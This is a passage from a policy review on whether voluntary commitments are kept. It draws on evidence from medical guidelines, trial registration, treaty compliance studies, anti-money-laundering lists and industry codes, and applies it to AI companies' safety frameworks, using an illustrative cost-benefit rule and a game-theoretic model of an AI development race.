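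Rigid limits could do much more harm to patients who had taken high doses for years. In its revised guideline, CDC (2022) said it had not intended its advice to be turned into laws and policies. It acknowledged that some doctors and organisations had treated the dose figures as fixed limits or cut patients' doses abruptly, and that this had contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal symptoms and suicidal behaviour. The new version moved the specific doses from the recommendations to the supporting text and warned against using them as absolute limits.

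Leaving out a specific number makes a guideline harder to misuse, but perhaps also harder to follow. The Dutch study of general practitioners found that they were much less likely to follow vague recommendations. A number makes the advice clearer to doctors, but legislators can also copy it into law. The panel writing the guideline can reduce the risk of misuse by stating what should happen at that number and who may make exceptions, though the 2016 guideline did some of this and insurers set limits anyway.

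### Registering trials and reporting their results

Researchers can mislead doctors by publishing only the clinical trial results they like. A public register of trials makes this harder, because anyone can see which trials took place and what they were supposed to measure.

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. The journals had no legal power, but researchers badly wanted to publish in them. According to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a 2007 US law requires certain trials to be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and their results to be reported within 12 months of collecting the final data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine those who don't comply $10,000 or more a day.

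Compliance became excellent for trials used to get drugs approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the law applied, companies registered 65 of 101 trials and posted results for 10. After it applied, they did both for all 41.

Doctors also seem to have got a more accurate picture of trial results after the law. Before it, 29 trials had no positive result. Of these, 10 went unpublished and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. After the law, six trials had no positive result, and one of them was published with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to rule out chance.

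A company seeking approval for a drug has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, but many other researchers have much less reason to. The FDA had not yet fined anyone when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the law. Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and the share rose to 64% when late results were included.

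Reporting can be far lower still without a legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that these universities had 1,468 completed trials on the US register without posted results. Only four of these trials were known to fall under the US law, although a court ruling that February had extended the law to many older trials. 1.6% of the universities' trials had met the World Health Organization's voluntary standard for prompt reporting. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals or on other registers, so these figures do not measure how much research was never made public.

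The law therefore seems to have helped even without fines, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Trials covered by the law differ from those outside it, and attitudes to hidden results were changing at the same time. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* looked at trials completed before the law and found that researchers had posted results for only 6 of 44. The journals' condition did nothing to raise this low starting rate, because it required only registration. Journals could check registration when a researcher wanted to publish with them, but nobody had similar leverage when the results fell due.

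### Recording a task and doing it

Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the checklist, and the nurse in the operating room often decided whether the team had completed it. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared such records with video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Danish hospital. Nurses had recorded 89% of checklist items as done, but the team had covered only 47% of them aloud and at the right time.

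The gap has possible explanations other than dishonesty by the nurses. The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, and one nurse had to tick all 28 items while colleagues came and went. The researchers also counted an item as missed if somebody checked it without speaking. However, the staff had agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual. The study covers a single operating room in Denmark, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar problem. Hospitals there described checklists as standard practice, while a statewide survey found inconsistent use.

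The Danish compliance rate also depends heavily on how compliance is defined. Teams did some version of the check before the first cut in every operation, which counts as 100% adherence by that measure. But they covered only 47% of the items, and the whole check typically took about 40 seconds. An official who asked only whether teams used the checklist would learn very little about how thoroughly they used it.

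When money or publicity depends on a record, people have a reason to improve the record, which is often easier than improving the work. This is symbolic compliance, though better records can also be useful because the next doctor needs to know what the last one did. Some measures are harder to improve without doing the work. A laboratory result requires someone to take a blood sample, and a video shows what the team did. An AI company's statement that it completed its safety tests is closer to the nurse's tick on a checklist, unless someone outside the company can examine the tests.

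### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

Even a perfect record of what people did would not show why they did it. The most common problem is a trend that was already under way, like the fall in infections in English units that had not yet joined the programme. Researchers can allow for a trend by projecting it forward and checking whether later results depart from it. This works only if the trend would otherwise have continued, and three months of data on each side, as in Ontario, give little basis for estimating a trend.

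A health system that introduces a checklist often adds training, new managers and a safety campaign at the same time. Surgical deaths in Scotland fell during a programme with many parts. The comparison with patients who did not have operations makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but it can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

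Reforms also tend to start when things are unusually bad. If a hospital's complication rate is usually 10% and it introduces a checklist after a year at 14%, the rate will probably fall even if nobody uses the checklist. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It matters most for rules that follow a scandal or hospitals chosen for their poor results, and less for a rule that covers a whole province.

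These problems can also hide a real benefit. If patients in Ontario had become sicker just as hospitals introduced the checklist, the checklist could have saved lives without lowering the death rate. Urbach and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and thought a hidden benefit was unlikely, because surgical results tend to improve over time.

A comparison group deals with many of these problems, but only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The four states without sepsis regulations were a good comparison for New York because their doctors had access to much the same research and drugs. The comparison between South Carolina hospitals that completed the voluntary programme and those that didn't is weaker, because whatever led a hospital to join and finish the programme may also have affected how its patients fared.

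## Statistical studies of states and companies that sign non-binding commitments

Selection effects also complicate studies of governments that sign agreements and companies that join industry codes. Political scientists have argued for about thirty years over how much of signers' good behaviour comes from having signed.

Most of the data in these studies concern treaties, which are legally binding, unlike soft law. In practice the difference is often small, because many treaties have no court to hear complaints and no penalty for a breach. A government that ignores such a treaty may risk little more than embarrassment.

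### Why most states keep most of their promises

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all countries keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, noted that people often repeated this claim but, as far as they knew, nobody had offered evidence for it. They doubted that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

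Chayes and Chayes thought it sensible to assume that states generally mean to comply with treaties. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they tend to follow the existing rule. States can also refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and they negotiate the terms of those they do sign. When a state appears to break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blamed ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to comply, or the time it takes to change an economy or a society.

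Ambiguous rules leave room for creative compliance, in which parties follow the wording but evade the purpose. International trade rules forbade import quotas, so American lawyers under President Nixon devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers nominally volunteered to limit their sales to the United States. Detailed wording leaves less room for interpretation, but it also creates loopholes. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests ran to two or three pages, while a later treaty on nuclear arsenals was as long as a telephone book, and perhaps only a few experts could understand or exploit such a text.

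If Chayes and Chayes are right, the way to improve compliance is to settle disputes over what an agreement means, help states that lack money or expertise, and make every state's conduct visible, and punishment would seldom be necessary.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but thought it dangerous to treat this as good news about cooperation, because states can choose treaties that are easy for them to keep. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

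Chayes and Chayes mention a finding that fits this explanation as well as their own. The political scientist Robert Keohane searched two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment became inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about keeping it. This could be because the United States takes its commitments seriously or because it rarely makes inconvenient ones.

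Downs and colleagues called a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty, like the Dutch medical recommendations that involved no change in doctors' routines, has high adherence but little effect.

They used a simple model of two countries with high tariffs to show why depth matters. Each country would like the other to cut its tariffs while keeping its own, so each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows quickly as the agreed cut gets larger. For a cut of 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two rounds is enough to make both countries comply. Even the threat of ending the deal permanently cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that promises need more enforcement when they are harder to keep.

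The historical evidence is more mixed. Downs and colleagues cite an American-Soviet agreement of the 1970s that allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. They also note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required those cuts. The naval treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly, in one case with a Japanese cruiser that was 20% larger than announced.

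But some later arms treaties required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. That may be true, but their measure is weak because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Any treaty that states have complied with can therefore be called shallow.

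States can also comply fully with a commitment that is too weak to achieve its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling agreement kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### How selection can imitate an effect

States that sign an agreement usually behave better than those that don't, but this can happen even when the agreement changes nothing. In an invented example, 50 of 100 governments want to end a harmful practice and the other 50 are reluctant. Whether or not they sign a pledge, 80% of the willing governments and 20% of the reluctant ones will end the practice. The willing governments are much more likely to sign, so signatories will end it more often than non-signatories.

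| | Signed | Of these, ended the practice | Did not sign | Of these, ended the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing governments | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Reluctant governments | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All governments | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

In the bottom row, signers do better by 36 percentage points, but a researcher who could tell willing governments from reluctant ones would compare signers with non-signers within each row and find no effect. No data set records willingness, so researchers have to infer it from other things a government does, or use statistical methods that try to allow for it without measuring it.

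### The dispute over one IMF rule

The best-known argument about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. For example, it must let a local company obtain foreign currency to pay for imported machinery. IMF members can delay acceptance indefinitely, but they can't withdraw it later. The IMF rarely punishes violations.

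Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure investors and traders, then comply to protect their reputation. Governments were also more likely to comply when others in their region did. Investors may overlook a violation that neighbouring governments also commit, because it reveals little about any one government.

The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years (26%) if they had signed, and in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) if they had not. After adjusting for economic growth, trade conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Much of the 50-point gap therefore had other causes, but the estimated effect of signing was still large.

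Von Stein (2005) argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that this estimate was still too large, and compared the usual method to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Countries that signed had often changed their behaviour well beforehand. About four years before signing, the share of them that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. IMF staff had encouraged this by pressing countries to remove their restrictions before signing. Even decades before they signed, these countries restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

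To account for willingness, von Stein used one model to estimate both which countries would sign and which would restrict payments. If some governments sign although their economies make them unlikely to, and also restrict payments less than their economies would predict, something missing from the data, such as political will, probably explains both. The model estimates the correlation between these two departures from prediction and removes the missing factor's influence from the apparent effect of signing. For signers the correlation was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1, so governments that signed unexpectedly also tended to restrict payments less than predicted.

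With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII worked mainly by screening out governments that were unlikely to comply, so investors could trust those that signed. The same may be true of the AI companies that signed safety commitments early.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can select governments that already expect to comply and still influence their behaviour. They argued that a government that has signed tries harder to avoid restrictions when a crisis makes them tempting. Even the improvement before signing might be an effect of the treaty, if governments changed their policies in order to sign.

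They also objected to the statistics. Much of the difference between the two estimates came from technical choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they reran von Stein's model without correcting for selection, the first-year estimate rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, a much smaller change than von Stein's account implied.

Simmons and Hopkins then paired signers with non-signers that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and resembled them in other ways. They used openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system as signs of political will. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large.

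The matching also weakens this result, because it covered only 42 to 47 of the 66 signers. In the matched group with published details, about two thirds of the signers still restricted payments in the year before they signed, whereas the typical signer had liberalised early. The IMF generally didn't let countries sign while restrictions were in place, so the entry requirement, rather than the promise, may explain part of the drop.

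Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined this question using a method that also allows for unmeasured causes but relies less on rigid assumptions. They concluded that both sides were partly right, because willing governments were more likely to sign and signing also restrained them. The restraint was weaker than Simmons had first estimated, but it lasted much longer.

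Almost two decades of work by three careful teams therefore suggests only that, for a single rule, signing probably helped by an uncertain amount. The rule was also a favourable case for such an effect, because the IMF published information on who was complying and investors had money at stake.

### Human rights treaties

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examines how much treaties achieve when other governments have little reason to retaliate against violations. Few outsiders lose money, for example, when a government tortures its own citizens. The data cover 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics.

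The table compares average ratings for countries that had ratified a treaty with those for countries that had not. A lower number is better on every measure.

| Treaty | Measure | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Torture Convention | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of that convention (optional) | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Lack of civil liberty, from 1 to 8 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
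| UN Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men's share of parliament | 91% | 93% |
| African Charter on Human Rights | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 2.65 |
| American Torture Convention | Torture, from 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 |

Countries that had ratified the UN treaties had slightly better practices on average than those that had not, but countries that had ratified the African and American treaties had worse ones. After Hathaway adjusted for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, ratification of several treaties was associated with worse practices than expected. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices across all countries, although ratification seemed to be associated with better practices in full democracies.

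Article 21 lets other countries file complaints against a government that has accepted it, so accepting it carries more risk than ratifying the convention alone. Among relatively democratic countries, 49% of those with the least torture and 51% of those with the most had ratified the convention. In the same two groups, 42% and 2% had accepted Article 21. Governments that tortured heavily were willing to condemn torture but very rarely allowed others to complain about it. This suggests that an observer can learn more from a government's willingness to accept scrutiny than from its signature on a statement of principle, though it doesn't show that Article 21 reduced torture.

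Hathaway's explanation for the poor results is that ratifying a treaty is an easy way for a government to express support for human rights. If outsiders reward the government for ratifying, it may face less pressure to change its behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but Hathaway acknowledges two others. Governments with bad records may be more eager to ratify, which would be selection in the opposite direction from the IMF case. Observers may also find out more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

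Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a similar result using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. None of six major UN human rights treaties was associated with better practice, and countries that had ratified more of them tended to repress more. In their model, an otherwise average democracy had an 18% chance of widespread repression if it had ratified none of the treaties and a 30% chance if it had ratified all six.

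Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that governments repressed less where their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. They argue that a government may ratify a treaty for show, but campaigners can then hold it to its word. But repressive governments also make it hard for people to join such organisations, which could explain the pattern instead. The study adjusted for how democratic each country was, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

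The apparent harm from ratification is more doubtful. It was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for changes that affected all countries over time. Christopher Fariss offered a reason in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014). The people who write annual human rights reports have looked harder and applied stricter standards over the decades, so a country whose behaviour hasn't changed can get a worse score than before. Countries have also ratified more treaties over the same period, and the two trends together can make treaties look harmful. In work published in 2018, Fariss corrected for the changing standards and found that ratification was associated with better human rights practices.

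Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a related problem by counting the words about torture in American government reports on 15 countries three years before each country ratified the torture convention, in the year of ratification, and three years after. They found no consistent increase, but a gradual rise in standards over decades would be hard to detect in such a small sample over such a short period. Human rights treaties now seem unlikely to make things worse in general. It is less clear whether they help, because Fariss's result could again be partly due to selection.

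### Pooling studies of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 evaluations of treaties on many subjects and pooled the results of the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

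They also compared design features and found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties more effective. This favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who expected treaties to work mainly through openness and help with compliance.

The comparison has the same weakness as the studies it draws on, because negotiators don't add enforcement to treaties at random. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if states accept it only when they already intend to comply, and less effective if they reserve it for the hardest problems. The finding is also an average across very different treaties, so openness may still work well in particular settings.

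### Public lists of countries that fall short

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and it cannot fine anyone. Instead, experts from other countries review each country's performance and publish ratings, and the FATF publicly lists countries with serious shortcomings.

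Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, examined the lists that the FATF has issued since 2010. Listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime as the recommendations require. Morse argues that banks and investors did much of the enforcing. They treated a listing as a warning and became more reluctant to do business with the country, which gave its government a reason to get off the list. Medical journals had similar power when they refused to publish unregistered trials.

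Other research supports the link with markets. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital flowing into a country fell by an average of 7.6% of its annual output when the FATF put it on the less severe of its two lists. Because the FATF doesn't choose countries at random, part of that fall may reflect the problems that led to the listing, or other differences between listed and unlisted countries. Still, the timing of new laws and the loss of foreign money both tend to support Morse's explanation.

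Laws have changed more than practice. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But only 9% were doing well at stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymously owned companies. A parliament can pass a law in a few months, while investigating shell companies takes trained staff and years of work. Reviewers also find investigations much harder to judge than laws, which they can check by reading.

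In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimates that the authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that banks and other businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recover. The percentage is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and it leaves out crimes that the rules deterred. But even if the true share were ten times higher, criminals would keep more than 99% of their money. The FATF seems to have had a large effect on legislation and a much smaller one on money laundering.

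### Industry codes

Companies that sign voluntary codes raise the same questions as states. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies worried about their reputation and stricter laws, and in 1989 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code on safety, pollution and dealings with the public. Members had to commit to it, but for more than a decade the association didn't require outside audits.

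*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, with those that did not. It used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than non-members of similar size and type of business, and they cut their emissions more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox suggested that without penalties, companies could join for the reputation and leave the costly improvements to others.

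The usual selection bias is reversed here, because dirtier companies had more to gain from the better image that membership could bring. Simply comparing members with non-members could therefore make a useful code look useless. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) by comparing members' plants with statistically similar non-members' plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

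In contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, also from 2013 and by the same two researchers, estimated that membership made accidents at a plant 69% less likely. One explanation is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution, so members had good reason to follow the parts of the code that prevent explosions. If that is right, the code worked where it helped companies do something already in their interest, as one would expect from a promise without enforcement.

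The UN Global Compact is broader and even easier to join. Since 2000, companies have signed up to a short list of principles on human rights, labour and the environment, with corruption added later. They must publish progress reports, and the Compact can remove them if they don't, but nobody systematically checks whether the reports are true.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members. Members improved on superficial measures of responsibility but did worse than non-members on more costly and fundamental ones. This fits the symbolic compliance that organisation theorists predicted, though the study relied on ratings of companies' conduct, which may miss some of it. Large, well-known companies may also face both more pressure to join and more scrutiny of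 their failings.

These programmes offered companies a better reputation with little checking. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when a company's promise to police itself leads to real improvement. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under one programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations, and companies that used it promised to keep monitoring themselves.

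Sites were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Inspecting competitors may matter because a company that spends money on compliance could lose business to one that doesn't. Government inspection and self-policing therefore seem to work better together. If a regulator relaxes its inspections because companies have promised to inspect themselves, it may make them less likely to keep that promise.

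Short and Toffel also found that sites were more likely to follow through on commitments made without an explicit threat of penalties. This is compatible with the finding on inspections. Regular inspections make it likely that somebody will notice a broken promise, while an explicit threat gives a company a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away. Short and Toffel argued that such a threat can also weaken managers' sense that complying is the right thing to do. Selection could produce the same pattern, because companies that volunteer without a threat were probably more willing to comply from the start.

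Sites with a poor record of obeying the law, where regulators had most reason to want an improvement, were significantly less likely to keep their commitment to police themselves. Some may have lacked the staff or equipment to do better, and others may never have meant to try.

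## How far findings about clinicians and states apply to AI companies

Some differences between clinicians and AI companies suggest that the companies will keep their promises better than clinicians follow guidelines, and others suggest that they will do worse. A GP deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic makes a small decision, will make it again the same week, and gains little from getting it wrong, whereas an AI company deciding whether to halt a dangerous model may have billions of dollars at stake and may face such a decision once a year or less.

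### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| | Clinicians | States | AI companies | The medical evidence is probably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of decisions | Many a day | Varies | A few major ones a year | Too gloomy about forgetting, too hopeful about feedback |
| Number | Very many | About 200 | About a dozen with frameworks | Too gloomy about monitoring, too hopeful about the harm from a few breaches |
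| Author of the rule | Usually an outside panel | The states themselves | Each company | Too gloomy about knowledge and agreement, too hopeful about what high adherence means |
| Gain from breaking it | Usually small | Sometimes large | Sometimes very large | Too hopeful |
| Pressure from rivals | Little | Often strong | Strong | Too hopeful |
| Possible punishment | Loss of licence, malpractice suits | Often only embarrassment | Lawsuits, some regulation | Too hopeful |

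Clinicians often miss a recommendation because they haven't read it, can't remember the details or run out of time. These problems should be minor at a company that wrote the rule itself and spends months preparing a release. Adherence rates in studies of medical records therefore probably underestimate how often AI companies will take easy, routine steps. But feedback may help AI companies less than it helps doctors. A doctor who learns that colleagues prescribe fewer antibiotics can prescribe fewer the next month, whereas a company that released a model too early may not face a similar decision for months, and by then the model, the tests and the framework may all have changed.

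Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of companies dominate the most advanced AI development. Outsiders can therefore watch each company more closely than a health service can watch each doctor. But each failure also matters more. If doctors give a useful drug to 95% of the patients who need it, they achieve most of the possible benefit. By contrast, if twelve AI companies each have a 95% chance of keeping a promise not to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and their decisions are independent, there is only a 54% chance that all twelve will keep it.

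A company is unlikely to write a rule it thinks is wrong, but it may write one that requires little, and it can change the rule later. An observer therefore learns less from high adherence at an AI company than from high adherence at a hospital.

Money is probably the largest difference. An unnecessary antibiotic might save a GP a few minutes of argument, while an early release can win a company customers and investment. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warned that one company's irresponsible behaviour could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that competition led OpenAI to squeeze months of safety testing into a week, though a complaint gives only one side's account.

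States resemble AI companies more closely than clinicians do, because they are also few, negotiate their own rules and compete with one another. But the more encouraging findings about states may not apply to AI companies. Investors helped to enforce the rules on payments and money laundering, but investors in an AI company may prefer a fast release. A government can also respond to a broken trade deal by raising its own tariffs, which hurts the offender, whereas an AI company that responds to a rival's broken safety promise by dropping its own makes everyone less safe.

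### Guidelines and promises in court

Clinicians answer to licensing boards, which can end their careers, and to malpractice courts. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, approved its first summary on medical malpractice. Hall (2025), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, explains that under this summary a jury may accept that a doctor gave proper care if the doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline, though the patient's lawyers can still dispute it. A departure from a single guideline is not enough to prove negligence, because there is often more than one acceptable treatment.

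Hall gives the example of a doctor who tells a low-risk woman that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. A federal task force recommends one every two years. If she turns out to have advanced breast cancer 20 months after her last scan, the doctor can cite the task force. She can cite the American Cancer Society's advice to have annual scans, but she will also need an expert to testify that the doctor's care was substandard.

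Guidelines played a fairly small direct part in malpractice claims in the early 1990s. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 claims from two insurers. Guidelines featured in 17, as evidence against the doctor in 12 and for the doctor in 4. These figures exclude claims that were never brought, and lawyers said that a guideline in the doctor's favour could dissuade them from suing. The threat of a lawsuit can also change behaviour without a trial, as it may have done with opioids.

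US courts give professions more say over their own standards than they give industries. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI company therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that it did what its rivals did. But according to van der Merwe and colleagues, if it falls short of the industry's safety standards, courts will usually treat that as strong evidence of negligence. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects that people suing a company may also cite its own AI policies and public statements as the standard it failed to meet.

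Complying with a self-written framework will probably protect a company less in court than complying with a guideline protects a doctor. Hall describes a case in which a court rejected a set of medical guidelines because it thought the organisation that wrote them was serving its members' interests in litigation. A judge could easily reach the same conclusion about a framework that an AI company wrote for itself.

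State governments have begun to cite AI companies' promises in lawsuits against them. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety and cite, among other examples, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had already sued under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. If such suits succeed, studies of industry codes without penalties will understate how much promises change AI companies' behaviour.

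However, Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is worrying because society relies on the same companies to discover those risks. Liability also can't deter harm beyond what a company can pay for. If a company is worth $500 billion, its shareholders lose their whole investment whether a disaster costs $500 billion or $5 trillion.

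### When keeping a promise pays

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A company keeps a promise when

*R* + *P* + *S* > *C* + *L*

*R* is the harm to the company's reputation if it breaks the promise. *P* is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. *S* is the value the company places on safety for its own sake. On the other side, *C* is the direct cost of keeping the promise and *L* is the value of the ground the company would lose to rivals.

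The table applies the rule to a cheap promise and an expensive one. All the numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | Publish a safety report | Halt a model for three months | Halt it when rivals must halt too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation (*R*) | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected penalty (*P*) | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Concern for safety (*S*) | 5 | 300 | 300 |
| **Total for keeping it** | **30** | **600** | **600** |
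| Direct cost (*C*) | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| Ground lost to rivals (*L*) | 3 | 800 | 100 |
| **Total against** | **5** | **1,200** | **500** |
| Decision | Keep | Break | Keep |

The company in the middle column would give up $300 million for safety and still breaks its promise, so a broken promise is weak evidence that a company never cared. A published report also does not show that the company would halt a model, because in this example publishing would be worthwhile even if the company did not care about safety.

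Binding rivals changes the company's decision only if it believes they will comply. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, it expects to lose $450 million to them, which raises the expected cost of halting to $850 million, and it breaks its promise. It would need to be about 86% confident that its rivals will comply to keep its promise. Outside inspection could therefore help by showing the company that its rivals are keeping their promises. A large fine could also be enough. If the fine were $1 billion and rivals faced no limits, the company would halt the model if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 70%.

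The terms also affect one another. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, even a company that cares about safety has less reason to halt, because halting prevents less harm. Concern for reputation can also work against safety. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty complaints over a school shooting in British Columbia, which accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety. Whether or not the accusation is true, a company that cares about its image may find it easier to hide a problem than to fix it, because the public can't punish what it doesn't know about.

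The rule treats a company as a single person adding up costs. This simplification is unrealistic for routine tests, which staff may run out of habit, much as Chayes and Chayes thought officials follow treaties. It is more realistic for a decision to halt an important model, because that decision will probably reach executives who know what a delay would cost.

### A model of promises in an AI race

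*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when such commitments work. In its model, two developers race to build an AI system. In each round, a developer either pays 1 unit for safety precautions or skips them and, in the main example, works 1.5 times as fast. The developers also share 4 units of income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete about 100 steps of work wins 10,000 units, which they share if they tie. A winner that skipped the precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

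If the chance of a disaster is 60%, their formulas give a developer these average pay-offs per round.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips them | 61 | 31 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by skipping the precautions. But if both skip them, each earns 31, whereas each would earn 51 if both took them. With these numbers, Han and colleagues find a conflict between private and common interest when the chance of a disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to take precautions anyway, and below it, both earn more on average if both skip them.

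Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe before the race. The promise takes effect only if both agree to it. They considered five strategies:

- promise and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others
- promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it
- promise and cheat
- refuse to promise and take risks openly
- refuse to promise but take precautions anyway

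Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread among 100 developers that tend to copy the most successful ones. The two kinds of developer that keep their promises take risks themselves if a rival won't make one, so reckless rivals can't exploit them. Punishment slows the cheat down, but it also slows the punisher somewhat.

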